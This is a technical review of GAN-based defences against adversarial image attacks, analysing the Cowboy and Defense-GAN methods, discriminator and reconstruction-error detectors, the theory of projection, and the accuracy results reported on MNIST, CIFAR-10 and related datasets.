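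Setting the threshold at the average score of clean images makes it much easier to catch every perturbed image. If clean scores spread evenly around that average, half of them fall below it, which would mean about 500 false alarms among the 1,000 clean images in each test. Smutny describes a consistent number of false alarms without giving a rate in the text, and accepts them because wrongly flagging a training image does little harm, since someone reviews the image or throws it away. At that rate, a classifier in daily use would have to clean or reject about half of its legitimate inputs.

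The perturbations are also large. Smutny tested only digits, and an ε of 0.2 is common for attacks on MNIST, where the digits are simple and classifiers are hard to fool. Attacks on colour photographs often use an ε of 0.05 or less.

Cowboy uses discriminator scores squeezed into the range 0 to 1, which makes a useful threshold harder to choose. The first version of Smutny's discriminators also returned scores in this range, and often gave about 0.99 to most images, whether correct or mislabelled. Smutny therefore removed the final squeezing step and used the raw output. Squeezing keeps images in the same order but compresses large differences. For example, raw scores of 5 and 8 become 0.993 and 0.9997, so the difference between such images has little effect on an average of squeezed scores.

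Smutny also tested whether each discriminator could reject other digits, using 500 images of its own digit and 4,500 of the others. The discriminator for 0 separated them clearly, and most of the others separated all but a few digits. But the discriminator for 4 scored 1s and 9s higher than 4s. Replacing a 4 with a 9 changes the image far more than a faint perturbation does, yet it raised the score. As the theory of the optimal discriminator predicts, the score doesn't reliably indicate how far an image is from the training data. Smutny recommends using discriminators only as a first layer alongside other methods.

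### Reconstruction error as an alternative score

Defense-GAN's generator can also serve as a detector. Samangouei and colleagues expected clean images to lie closer to the generator's range than attacked ones, so they used the distance as the score. The search for the closest generated image, $G(z^*)$, is already part of cleaning, and the detector adds only a comparison with a threshold θ:

$$\lVert G(z^*) - x \rVert_2^2 \ge \theta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{attack}$$

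The detection tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The attacker had no access to the classifier and used FGSM on a substitute model trained to imitate it. The reconstruction error was computed for every test image before and after the attack, and ROC curves were drawn for different settings. Detection worked well when the search had many gradient steps and many random restarts (new searches from different latent codes). The number of restarts mattered a great deal because a single search can get stuck far from the best match, which gives even a clean image a large error and raises a false alarm.

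Smaller perturbations were harder to detect. When ε was very small, the detector could no longer catch many attacks without flagging many clean images. To see roughly why, suppose that the generator's closest match to a clean digit has an average squared error of 0.01 per pixel. FGSM changes each pixel by up to ε, which adds about ε² to this error if the generator can't reproduce any of the perturbation. An ε of 0.3 adds 0.09, raising the error tenfold to 0.10. An ε of 0.1 only doubles the error, and an ε of 0.02 adds just 0.0004, which the ordinary variation between clean digits would hide.

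The same reasoning suggests the method should fail wherever the generator reproduces clean images poorly. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2021) found this failure on CIFAR-10 in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*. They used an AC-GAN, whose generator takes a class label as well as the latent code, and whose discriminator returns class probabilities as well as a realness score. They tested FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks in which the attacker chose the wrong label to aim for and did not know about the detector.

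They measured the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-alarm rate of 20%. Dividing this area by 0.2 gives the average share of attacks caught over that range. Random guessing would catch 10% on average. The ranges below cover the three attack settings they used on both datasets.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, using the label the classifier chose | 76–81% | 9–13% |
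| f-AnoGAN, an earlier GAN detector that doesn't use class labels | 44–50% | 28–29% |
| AC-GAN discriminator, realness score and class probability combined | 93–99% | 91–95% |

On CIFAR-10, detecting adversarial images by reconstruction error worked about as well as guessing, because the generator reproduced even clean photographs badly. It was also slow, taking about 3 seconds per image on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, while the discriminator took 0.002 seconds or less.

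The discriminator's results are weaker support for Cowboy than they seem, because the detector adds the logarithm of the realness score to the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator gives to the classifier's label. Suppose someone alters a 6 so that the classifier labels it 7. The discriminator, a separate network, may still classify the image as a 6 and give "7" a probability of only 0.01. With a realness score of 0.9, the total is −4.7. A clean 7 with the same realness score and a class probability of 0.95 gets −0.16, so the detector would catch this attack even if the perturbation hadn't affected the realness score.

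Wang, Miller and Kesidis don't report results for the realness score alone, so the class probability may account for most of the success. They say that an ordinary GAN's discriminator often fails to detect the perturbation in an attacked image. This is consistent with Cowboy's plots, since attacked images can score lower on average even if many of them have scores typical of clean images.

Small perturbations also seem hard to detect with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), scores from such a model were similar for clean CIFAR-10 images and those altered with FGSM, while pictures of butterflies and handwritten digits scored much further from the clean images. This doesn't test a discriminator, but it suggests that attacked photographs are among the harder anomalies to detect.

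### Training a discriminator for detection

Recent work has had more success with discriminators by changing their training data. *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) trained one to tell real image patches from the output of a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that can also generate new images. The autoencoder's rebuilt images lack fine detail, so the discriminator learns to detect blur. Training on generated images as well should make it sensitive to excess detail, such as noise. On corrupted versions of photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, the AUROC was 97.2 in the results table and 95.5 in the abstract.

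DisCoPatch shows that a discriminator can detect faint changes without training on corrupted images. But the method relies on batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using the average and spread of the current batch. Caetano and colleagues fill each batch with 64 patches from the same image, so that the batch statistics reveal what is unusual about that image. Cowboy's GAN has no batch normalisation, and the DisCoPatch experiments don't include adversarial attacks.

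They also report false-positive rates at a true-positive rate of 95%, which Cowboy's experiment does not. These rates can differ even when the AUROC is almost the same. On two collections of unfamiliar photographs, the AUROC was 94.3 and 94.4, but the false-positive rates were 39.0% and 29.7%.

Training the discriminator on attacked images is more direct, but the result depends on where those images come from. *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition* (2021) describes a GAN whose generator learned to produce adversarial versions of faces while the discriminator tried to recognise them. The discriminator ended up scoring every image at about 0.5, altered or not. Theory predicts this when a generator learns to match the images it imitates, but a discriminator that had learned nothing would give the same result.

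In *AEGIS*, Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) use a fixed set of attacks instead. Their discriminator sorts images into six classes: clean, FGSM, PGD, and three kinds of attack that go beyond faint pixel changes. Patch attacks add a conspicuous region, geometric attacks rotate or warp the image, and functional attacks alter properties such as texture. They trained the discriminator on 100,000 clean and 100,000 attacked images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. It is called SemantiGAN, but it is closer to an ordinary classifier trained on labelled attacks than to Cowboy's discriminator.

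Boughdiri and colleagues' detector caught 89.6% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. Cowboy's experiment lacks figures of this kind. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, only 2.3% of the detector's alarms would be true, about the same as in the invented example. The published precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 93.4%, but it should be about 99% on the test set as described, which has five attacked images for every clean one. Boughdiri and colleagues may have calculated precision separately for each class, but they don't explain the figure.

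The full system adds two stages after the discriminator. One measures how much a classifier's predictions change when the system flips, blurs or compresses the image, and the other uses these measurements to make a decision and estimate its uncertainty. Removing the discriminator lowered the AUROC from 92.1 to 87.5. However, the published algorithm bases its final decision only on the measured prediction changes, so it's unclear how the discriminator contributes.

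Training on known attacks leaves the detector weaker on others. The full system had an average AUROC of 91.8 on the five attack types it was built for, including 96.1 on FGSM. AUROC fell to 86.5 when PGD was combined with rotation and scaling, although the training data contained PGD and geometric attacks separately. For attacks absent from training, including Carlini-Wagner, Boughdiri and colleagues cite values of about 84 to 86.

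*NCCR* (2025) reports a similar problem with a non-GAN detector. When trained on FGSM images, it detected both FGSM and PGD with an AUROC above 99. It was much weaker on the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes a few pixels heavily instead of many pixels slightly, and did well on that attack only after training on it. FGSM and PGD leave similar traces, so success on both is weak evidence that a detector will handle a different kind of attack. Cowboy's discriminator doesn't depend on particular attacks during training, but all five attacks in its test also spread small changes across the image.

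## How does projection clean an image?

Cowboy and Defense-GAN both clean an image by projecting it onto the generator's range, which means replacing it with the closest image the generator can produce. A generator trained only on clean digits is poor at reproducing a faint pattern laid over a digit, so the projected image should leave most of that pattern out. Defense-GAN measures closeness by pixel differences alone, while Cowboy also uses the discriminator's score.

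### Searching for the closest image

Defense-GAN looks for the latent code $z^*$ with the smallest reconstruction error:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2$$

No formula gives this code directly, because $G$ is a deep network. Samangouei and colleagues search for it instead:

1. Draw $R$ random latent codes.
2. Improve each code by $L$ steps of gradient descent on the reconstruction error.
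3. Of the $R$ resulting images, keep the one closest to the input.
4. Give that image to the classifier.

In theory, projection should leave clean images almost unchanged. If the networks are large enough and the generator's distribution converges to that of the real data during training, the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one shrinks to zero. There is no equivalent result for perturbations. Samangouei and colleagues only hypothesise that projection reduces them, reasoning that perturbations follow a different distribution from the training images.

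Projection repeats the search from different starting points because a single search can get stuck, for example at the 1 that best matches an input 7. With 100 steps per search, a classifier correctly labelled 70% of unattacked MNIST digits after projection from one start, and 99.7% after projection from 20.

More steps aren't always better. The search has no clean image to compare against, so it compares generated images with the attacked one. The image with the lowest error is therefore the one that best imitates the digit and the perturbation together. If each step removes 10% of the remaining mismatch in the digit's overall shape but only 0.1% in some faint detail, then after 50 steps the search has matched 99.5% of the shape and 5% of the detail. After 1,600 steps, it has matched 80% of the detail, including any part of the perturbation that the generator can imitate.

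Samangouei and colleagues saw this pattern on MNIST. Accuracy on images attacked with FGSM peaked at 93% after 400 steps and fell to 91% after 1,600, while accuracy on unattacked images kept rising. Cowboy runs 5,000 steps, but the step sizes may differ, so the counts aren't directly comparable.

A search can also stop when an error falls below a preset threshold, rather than after a fixed number of steps. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026) describes such a search over the latent codes of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. A lower threshold gives stronger cleaning but takes more computation. The error measures how much a code changes when the model turns it towards noise and then back, so it reflects how well the image suits the model rather than how closely it matches the attacked input.

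The search is slow because every step runs the generator forwards and backwards. On one graphics card, 50 steps from a single start took Samangouei and colleagues 0.14 seconds per image. Twenty starts took 0.21 seconds because the searches can run in parallel. The steps within a search must run one after another, so 5,000 steps from a single start would take about 14 seconds at the same rate. *Invert and Defend* (2019) replaces Defense-GAN's search with an encoder, a network trained to estimate the latent code directly from the image.

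### Cowboy's objective

Santhanam and Grnarova want the replacement $G(z)$ to be close to the input $x$ and to lie on the data manifold. They model each requirement as a probability. For closeness they use a Gaussian density centred at $x$, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ for each of the $n$ pixels:

$$\frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{n/2}} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

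For lying on the manifold they use the discriminator's score, $D(G(z))$. They treat the two requirements as independent, so they multiply the two expressions and look for the code that makes the product largest. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The factor in front of the exponential doesn't depend on $z$, so it can go. Reversing the sign then gives a quantity to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2 - \log D(G(z))$$

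The algorithm draws one random code $z_0$ and repeats the update $z_i = z_{i-1} - \eta \nabla_z \mathcal{L}(z_{i-1})$, where $\eta$ is the step size. It returns the image that the generator generates from the last code. It doesn't restart from other random codes, which is surprising given how much restarts helped Defense-GAN. The discriminator term might steer the search away from malformed images, but it could also keep the search stuck at a realistic image of the wrong digit.

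The constant $\sigma$ sets how much extra reconstruction error a better score can offset. Suppose code A gives an image with a squared error of 4 and a score of 0.2, while code B gives one with a squared error of 5 and a score of 0.9.

| $\sigma$ | Objective for A | Objective for B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 1.61 = 3.61 | 2.5 + 0.11 = 2.61 | B |
| 0.58 | 5.95 + 1.61 = 7.56 | 7.43 + 0.11 = 7.54 | almost tied |
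| 0.5 | 8 + 1.61 = 9.61 | 10 + 0.11 = 10.11 | A |

The exact tie occurs when B's extra error, $1/(2\sigma^2)$, equals its advantage in log score, $\log(0.9/0.2) = 1.50$, which gives $\sigma \approx 0.577$. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the discriminator no longer affects the result, and Cowboy's objective becomes Defense-GAN's. If $\sigma$ is very large, the input has almost no effect, and the search looks for any image that scores well, whatever digit it shows.

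Taken literally, $\sigma$ is the typical difference between a pixel of the input and the same pixel of the clean image. An FGSM attack with ε at 0.3 therefore suggests a $\sigma$ of about 0.3. At that setting, a rise in the discriminator's score from 0.2 to 0.9 would offset only 0.27 of extra squared error, summed over the whole image. If the best match has a squared error of 0.01 per pixel, its total over 784 pixels is 7.84, so the discriminator would mainly affect the choice between candidates with nearly equal errors. An operator who wants it to have more influence has to set $\sigma$ higher than the typical pixel difference.

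A value of $\sigma$ that works well for one dataset also may not suit another. The squared error adds up over all pixels, while the discriminator gives a single score per image, so the same $\sigma$ gives the discriminator less weight in a larger image. Santhanam and Grnarova say that they tried different values and will discuss the effect, but the section they refer to contains only a comparison with Defense-GAN, which doesn't show how sensitive the method is to $\sigma$.

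*Semantic Image Inpainting with Deep Generative Models* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) had already combined a reconstruction term with a discriminator term, in a search used to fill holes in photographs. The reconstruction term compared the generated image with the visible pixels, and the discriminator term was $\lambda \log(1 - D(G(z)))$, with $\lambda = 0.003$. Without the discriminator term, the search produced implausible faces in some of the paper's examples.

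The two discriminator terms are steepest at opposite ends of the score range. If $D$ is the discriminator's score, Cowboy's term has a slope of size $1 - D$ with respect to the raw output before the final sigmoid, and the term from Yeh and colleagues has a slope of size $\lambda D$. For an image that scores 0.01, the slopes are 0.99 and $0.01\lambda$. Cowboy's term therefore does more to improve an image that looks clearly wrong to the discriminator, provided the raw output still changes with the image there.

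### What the derivation leaves out

Cowboy's objective only partly matches Bayes' rule. Under that rule, the probability that a candidate is the original clean image is proportional to the likelihood (the probability of seeing the input if that candidate were the original) multiplied by the prior (how common the candidate is among real images). The Gaussian term is a reasonable likelihood, but the discriminator's score doesn't work as a prior because it reflects a ratio of densities, not how common an image is.

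Suppose two candidates match the input equally well. At the first, real and generated images both have a density of 0.01, so its optimal discriminator score is 0.5. At the second, the density is 0.000009 for real images and 0.000001 for generated ones, so its optimal score is 0.9. Cowboy ranks the second higher, although the first is over a thousand times more common among real images.

Cowboy's objective, like Defense-GAN's, also leaves out the distribution of the latent codes, so the search can reach codes unlike those used in training. GAN training usually draws each number in the code from a standard normal distribution. A code of 100 such numbers almost always has a length close to 10, so the generator gets practically no training on codes of length 20. Codes that long may produce images unlike any in the training data, and some of those images may match the perturbation better than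 a clean digit does.

Others who searched latent codes discouraged or prevented large ones. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, reconstructed images from a small number of noisy measurements and added $\lambda \lVert z \rVert^2$ to the error, which favours codes with a small norm. The best $\lambda$ was 0.1 for digits and 0.001 for faces, although the two experiments also used different generators and pixel scales. Yeh and colleagues drew their codes from the range −1 to 1 and forced them back into it after every step, which gave more stable results.

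Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, show how to combine the code distribution with the discriminator. An energy-based model gives each point a number called its energy, and points with lower energy are more probable. For an optimal discriminator, $D/(1-D)$ equals the density of real images divided by that of generated ones. The logarithm of this ratio is the discriminator's logit, $d(x)$, so

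$$p_{\text{data}}(x) = p_g(x)\, e^{d(x)}$$

The logit therefore shows how to correct the generator. Images that it produces too rarely have a positive logit and should become more frequent, while those that it produces too often should become less so. Applied to latent codes with the original distribution $p_0(z)$, this correction gives the energy

$$E(z) = -\log p_0(z) - d(G(z))$$

Che and colleagues prove that codes drawn according to this energy produce images with exactly the real distribution, if the discriminator is optimal and the generator can produce every kind of real image. They used this sampling method to generate better images, not to clean attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, it raised the Inception Score, which measures how recognisable and varied generated images are, from 8.22 to 9.09 without further training. This is good evidence that a trained discriminator has information that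 can guide a search over latent codes.

Adding Cowboy's Gaussian term to this energy gives an objective with a clearer justification. For normally distributed codes it is, apart from a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2 - \log\frac{D(G(z))}{1 - D(G(z))}$$

For codes A and B, the logits are −1.39 and 2.20. If the codes are equally long, B's advantage grows from 1.50 to 3.58, and B has the lower total until $\sigma$ falls to about 0.37. But if B's squared length exceeds A's by 8, the middle term adds 4 to B's total, which more than cancels the advantage. The logit also makes improvements near the top of the scale count for more. Raising a score from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers this objective by 2.40, compared with only 0.10 for Cowboy's.

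If the generator is perfect, the discriminator's score is constant, so Cowboy's objective reduces to Defense-GAN's. The new objective still favours probable codes in that case. This is an improvement but not a complete solution, because when some kinds of image occupy far more codes than others, the most probable code may not produce the most probable kind of image.

The discriminator also can't help when the generator is unable to produce the right image. Che and colleagues partly address this by adding a small amount of adjustable noise to the generator's output, so the search can move slightly outside the generator's range. In cleaning, this noise would also make it easier for part of the perturbation to remain in the image.

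### Why projection removes noise

The simplest case is a flat range, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. Suppose that clean images lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace of an $n$-dimensional image space, and that a noisy image is a clean one plus random noise with the same average strength in every direction. If we rotate the axes so that the first $k$ span the subspace, projection keeps the noise along those $k$ axes and removes the rest. On average, the noise's energy (its squared $L_2$ norm) is spread evenly over all $n$ axes, so projection keeps $k/n$ of it.

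A perturbation of 0.3 per pixel in an MNIST image has an $L_2$ norm of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 and an energy (squared norm) of 70.6. If it behaved like random noise, projecting it from $n = 784$ dimensions onto a subspace of $k = 100$ would keep $k/n$, or 12.8%, of that energy, leaving an energy of 9.0 and a norm of 3.0. The norm shrinks less than the energy because it is multiplied by $\sqrt{k/n}$ rather than $k/n$.

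A similar result can hold for a generator, even though its range is curved. In *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove that a search over latent codes reduces the energy of random noise to a share proportional to $k/n$, up to factors that depend on the network's size and depth. They also prove that their search doesn't get stuck, whereas Defense-GAN's restarts only make getting stuck less likely. Before each step, their method checks whether reversing all the code's signs gives a smaller error, and switches to the reversed code if it does. This avoids the one region, roughly opposite the right code, where plain gradient descent could stop.

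The proof assumes a generator with random weights and layers that grow quickly in size, so it doesn't cover a trained GAN. So Heckel and colleagues also tested generators taken from autoencoders trained on MNIST, with codes of 10 and 20 numbers. The error again grew in proportion to the energy of the added noise, and about twice as fast with the longer code, as the formula predicts. But with no noise, the shorter code gave the larger error because it couldn't represent the digits as well.

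Cleaning involves a trade-off that a better search can't avoid. The smaller the generator's range, the more noise projection removes, but the more of the digit it removes too. Colour photographs vary in many more ways than digits, so the generator needs a larger range to avoid damaging clean images.

### When an attacker chooses the noise

The $k/n$ argument depends on the noise having no preferred direction. But an attacker chooses the direction, and projection leaves the perturbation, of norm 8.4, unchanged if it lies entirely within a flat range.

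A curved range can make things worse. Suppose the clean image is at distance $r$ from the range and the perturbation has norm $\lVert\delta\rVert$. Some generated image is then within $r + \lVert\delta\rVert$ of the attacked image, so the closest one is too. Since the attacked image is itself $\lVert\delta\rVert$ from the clean one, the output can be as far as $r + 2\lVert\delta\rVert$ from the clean image. A 4 that has been perturbed just past halfway to a 9 can nearly reach this limit if nothing in the range lies between them, because projection moves it the rest of the way to the 9. Bora and colleagues' error bound for arbitrary noise likewise includes a term for the full norm of the noise. Heckel and colleagues point out that such a bound can't show that any denoising takes place.

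Oblivious attacks don't target these directions, and there is good reason to expect their perturbations to point mostly away from the data. Consider a network trained on images that all lie in a flat subspace. Each gradient update to its first layer is a combination of training images, so it can't change the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace. Without a penalty that shrinks the weights, that part stays at its random starting values, and the network's output can change steeply as an image moves off the subspace. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves this for two-layer networks and shows that the perpendicular gradient is larger when the subspace has fewer dimensions. An attack that follows the gradient will then put much of its perturbation in these perpendicular directions, where projection can remove it.

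*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports measuring this on real images. An autoencoder was used to build a flat approximation of the data manifold around each test image. Projecting each PGD perturbation onto that approximation split it into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The first two columns below are calculated from the published ratios of norms.

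| Dataset | Energy along the manifold, PGD | Energy along the manifold, random noise | Share of the attack's effect due to that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.4% | 2.0% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 3.3% | 2.4% | 2% |

The last column compares how far each perturbation moved the classifier's output from the correct class towards the wrong one. Projection onto these flat approximations would remove over 90% of the energy and of the effect, which strongly supports cleaning against PGD from an oblivious attacker. On MNIST, though, about 3.6 times as much energy would remain as the random-noise formula predicts. The photograph results also cover less than the dataset names suggest, because each autoencoder learned only two classes, such as planes and cars.

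An attacker can still succeed within the manifold by using more of the allowed perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) analyses classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat. If the smallest perturbation that fools such a classifier on a 784-pixel image has a norm of 1, noise in a random direction needs a norm of about √784 = 28 to fool it. An attacker who can choose the best direction within a random 100-dimensional subspace needs a norm of only about √(784/100) = 2.8. So a residue with a norm of 3.0 can be harmless if its direction is random, but can still change the label if an attacker chose that direction.

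Restricting an attack to the manifold of real images increases the perturbation it needs by a similar factor, even though the manifold isn't a random subspace. In the experiments of *The Dimpled Manifold Model*, a PGD attack restricted to the manifold needed perturbations 3.6 times as large as an unrestricted one on MNIST, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the restricted perturbations had an average norm of 1.87, or only about 0.03 per pixel. On MNIST they often changed the digit visibly, for example by adding a loop to a 7 so that it looked like a 9. Some of these may no longer count as adversarial examples, because a person might change the label too.

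Projection can still be part of the best defence against a deliberate attack. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (2023) derives the best linear method for recovering a signal from a flat subspace under worst-case noise, in the limit of many dimensions. The method projects onto the subspace and then shrinks the result towards zero, more strongly if the attacker's noise has more energy. If that energy exceeds the signal's, the best estimate is zero, because the attacker can cancel the signal completely. Projection removes all the noise it can without changing the signal, but it can't separate the remaining noise from the signal, and an attacker who knows about the defence can exploit this.

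### Independence from the attack

Neither Defense-GAN nor Cowboy needs attacked images to clean an input. *Fragile by Design* (2025) lists compatibility with any classifier as an advantage of cleaning methods in general.

The results can still depend on the attack, because the best settings vary with the perturbation. The best number of steps depends on how soon the search begins to rebuild the perturbation, and the best $\sigma$ depends on the perturbation's size. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers of steps and restarts may be hard to choose without knowing the attack.

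The choice of distance also affects which perturbations most influence the search. Under squared error, one pixel changed by 1 counts as much as 100 pixels changed by 0.1, so a few heavily altered pixels can strongly affect the result. Yeh and colleagues found that the sum of absolute differences, which gives such pixels less weight, worked slightly better for filling holes in images.

Measuring distance in $L_\infty$ matches an attack limited in that norm, but this distance can be hard to minimise by gradient descent. It depends only on the pixel that differs most, so each step responds to very little of the image. In *An Inexact Augmented Lagrangian Framework for Nonconvex Optimization with Nonlinear Constraints* (2019), plain gradient descent and Adam, a refinement of it, both failed to minimise the $L_\infty$ distance to a noisy MNIST image over 3,000 steps, while a more elaborate method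 succeeded in 2,000.

In *APE-GAN*, by contrast, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) train the generator to take an attacked image, rather than a random code, and return the clean original. They make the training pairs by attacking clean images with FGSM. The generator's loss is a weighted sum of two terms: the average squared difference between its output and the clean image, and a term that is lower when the discriminator rates the output as real. The discriminator learns to distinguish clean images from the generator's outputs.

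Once trained, APE-GAN cleans an image in a single pass, with no search, restarts or stopping rule. Its generator is trained to output the clean image, so reproducing the perturbation raises its loss during training. Defense-GAN's search can lower its error by reproducing the perturbation, which is a basic weakness of projection. APE-GAN can also copy details of the input that Defense-GAN's generator couldn't produce, because its output doesn't have to come from a short random code.

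A generator trained to clean images isn't guaranteed to remove a pattern it hasn't learned to recognise. Shen and colleagues trained theirs on FGSM images. On MNIST, the classifier's error rate after cleaning was below 3% for FGSM and for four attacks absent from training. But it was 39% for the Jacobian-based saliency map attack and 27% for the version of Carlini-Wagner that alters as few pixels as possible. Unlike FGSM, both of these attacks change a few pixels heavily.

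## How much accuracy does cleaning recover?

Across Santhanam and Grnarova's four datasets and five attacks, the classifier was right on an average of 88% of images before the attacks, 20% after them and 50% after cleaning. Individual results range from 13% to 81%. Projection accounts for most of the recovery, and the discriminator term adds about five percentage points.

### Cowboy's results

Santhanam and Grnarova ran 5,000 cleaning steps on the attacked test images. The top row of the table shows accuracy without an attack. Each cell below it shows accuracy under attack, then accuracy after cleaning.

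| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| FGSM | 0.12 → 0.78 | 0.11 → 0.44 | 0.30 → 0.53 | 0.34 → 0.72 |
| PGD | 0.02 → 0.81 | 0.07 → 0.48 | 0.06 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.60 |
| BIM | 0.02 → 0.15 | 0.07 → 0.13 | 0.20 → 0.47 | 0.16 → 0.49 |
| MIM | 0.03 → 0.45 | 0.08 → 0.32 | 0.21 → 0.43 | 0.15 → 0.48 |
| VAM | 0.32 → 0.43 | 0.50 → 0.34 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 0.67 → 0.76 |

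The best of these results is an improvement from 2% to 81%. The paper's introduction gives it as "0.02% to 0.81%", but those numbers are fractions, not percentages.

How much accuracy cleaning recovers depends heavily on the attack. Santhanam and Grnarova call the procedure independent of the type of attack, which is true of its training, since that uses no attacked images, but not of its results. On MNIST, PGD and BIM both cut accuracy to 0.02, and cleaning restores it to 0.81 after PGD but only 0.15 after BIM. This gap is strange because PGD is essentially BIM with a random starting point. The two attacks probably ran with different budgets, step sizes or numbers of steps, but the paper's main text doesn't give these settings.

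Projection can work well against BIM. In *PuVAE*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019) tested Defense-GAN against BIM on MNIST with ε at 0.3, and two classifiers labelled 87% and 89% of the cleaned digits correctly. When Santhanam and Grnarova tested Defense-GAN against BIM in the Cowboy experiment, they got 12%. The attacks differed, since Hwang and colleagues aimed each one at a randomly chosen wrong label, but a gap this large suggests that something in the Cowboy setup made BIM unusually damaging.

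VAM on Fashion-MNIST is the only case in which cleaning lowered accuracy, from 0.50 to 0.34. At least 16 of every 100 images went from a correct label to a wrong one, about a third of those still labeled correctly after the attack. Cleaning always risks changing what an image shows, and when an attack is weak, there is less lost accuracy to recover.

These figures seem to describe cleaning alone, because the paper doesn't mention applying the detector's threshold first.

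### What the discriminator adds

Santhanam and Grnarova also cleaned the same kinds of attacked images with their own run of Defense-GAN, which searches using reconstruction error alone. The difference in accuracy between the two methods is the best available estimate of how much the discriminator term adds.

| Dataset | Defense-GAN, mean of five attacks | Cowboy, mean of five attacks | Mean gain (points) | Range of gains (points) |
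|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 0.52 | 7.2 | 3 to 13 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.34 | 2.0 | 0 to 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 9.0 | 6 to 11 |
| SVHN | 0.58 | 0.61 | 3.4 | 0 to 6 |

Cowboy did better than projection alone in 18 of the 20 comparisons and tied in the other two, PGD on Fashion-MNIST and BIM on SVHN. Its mean gain over projection is 5.4 points. Projection alone raised mean accuracy by 24 points, so the discriminator accounts for a little under a fifth of the total improvement.

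The 18 wins and no losses are weaker evidence than they seem because the 20 comparisons aren't independent. They appear to involve only four GANs, one per dataset, and a GAN whose discriminator happens to guide the search well would help against all five attacks. If the discriminator term did nothing and each dataset's average were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would rise one time in 16.

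The choice of σ, the discriminator's weight in the search, could also inflate the gain. Cowboy turns into Defense-GAN as σ approaches zero, so anyone who tries several values, including very small ones, and keeps the one with the best test accuracy is almost certain to match or beat Defense-GAN. Santhanam and Grnarova don't say how they chose σ.

Still, independent evidence suggests that pixel distance alone is a poor guide to how well a classifier will recognise a reconstruction. *Invert and Defend* compares two ways of reconstructing unattacked CIFAR-10 photographs with a GAN. A direct search over latent codes gave a mean squared error of 0.03, and a trained encoder gave 0.10. But a classifier recognised 59% of the encoder's reconstructions and only 44% of those from the search. The encoder was trained with a discriminator that penalised unrealistic reconstructions. Training without it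 lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 60.3%, but that version also dropped another part of the loss, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the discriminator. Cowboy's term would probably also raise accuracy by a few points.

### Defense-GAN's varying results

Cowboy's Defense-GAN baseline was weak. Santhanam and Grnarova's run reached an accuracy of 0.74 on MNIST digits attacked with FGSM, while Samangouei and colleagues had reported 0.96 to 0.99 when the attacker had the classifier's weights and 0.88 to 0.94 when the attacker used a substitute classifier. Other groups have since rerun Defense-GAN. In *Defense-VAE*, for example, Li and Ji (2018) ran the published code on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on FGSM-attacked images after Defense-GAN cleaned them. Ranges cover different classifiers or substitutes.

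| Run | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samangouei and colleagues, white-box | 0.96–0.99 | 0.63–0.90 | not tested |
| Samangouei and colleagues, substitute | 0.88–0.94 | 0.37–0.59 | not tested |
| Hwang and colleagues | 0.85–0.86 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.30 |
| *Invert and Defend* | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Santhanam and Grnarova | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Li and Ji, white-box | not tested | not tested | 0.34–0.52 |

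On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, every run used an ε of 0.3, except possibly those of Santhanam and Grnarova, whose main text doesn't give the value. On CIFAR-10, Hwang and colleagues used 0.06, *Invert and Defend* used about 0.03, and Li and Ji used 0.3, so the CIFAR-10 column mixes attacks of very different strengths.

Several differences could explain the 0.74. Samangouei and colleagues used a Wasserstein GAN because it trains more stably, while Santhanam and Grnarova used an ordinary GAN with little training and no tuning. Santhanam and Grnarova also ran 5,000 search steps instead of 200, and a longer search can rebuild more of the perturbation. The classifiers also differed, since the one in the white-box results was trained on the generator's reconstructions and so had learned to classify images with their flaws.

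My guess is that restarts were the largest factor, but the paper doesn't state how many the rerun used.

With 100 search steps, Samangouei and colleagues' classifier for ordinary images correctly labelled 50% of attacked digits with one start, 89% with ten and 93% with twenty. If the rerun used a single start, as Cowboy does, that would help explain why it scored well below the original.

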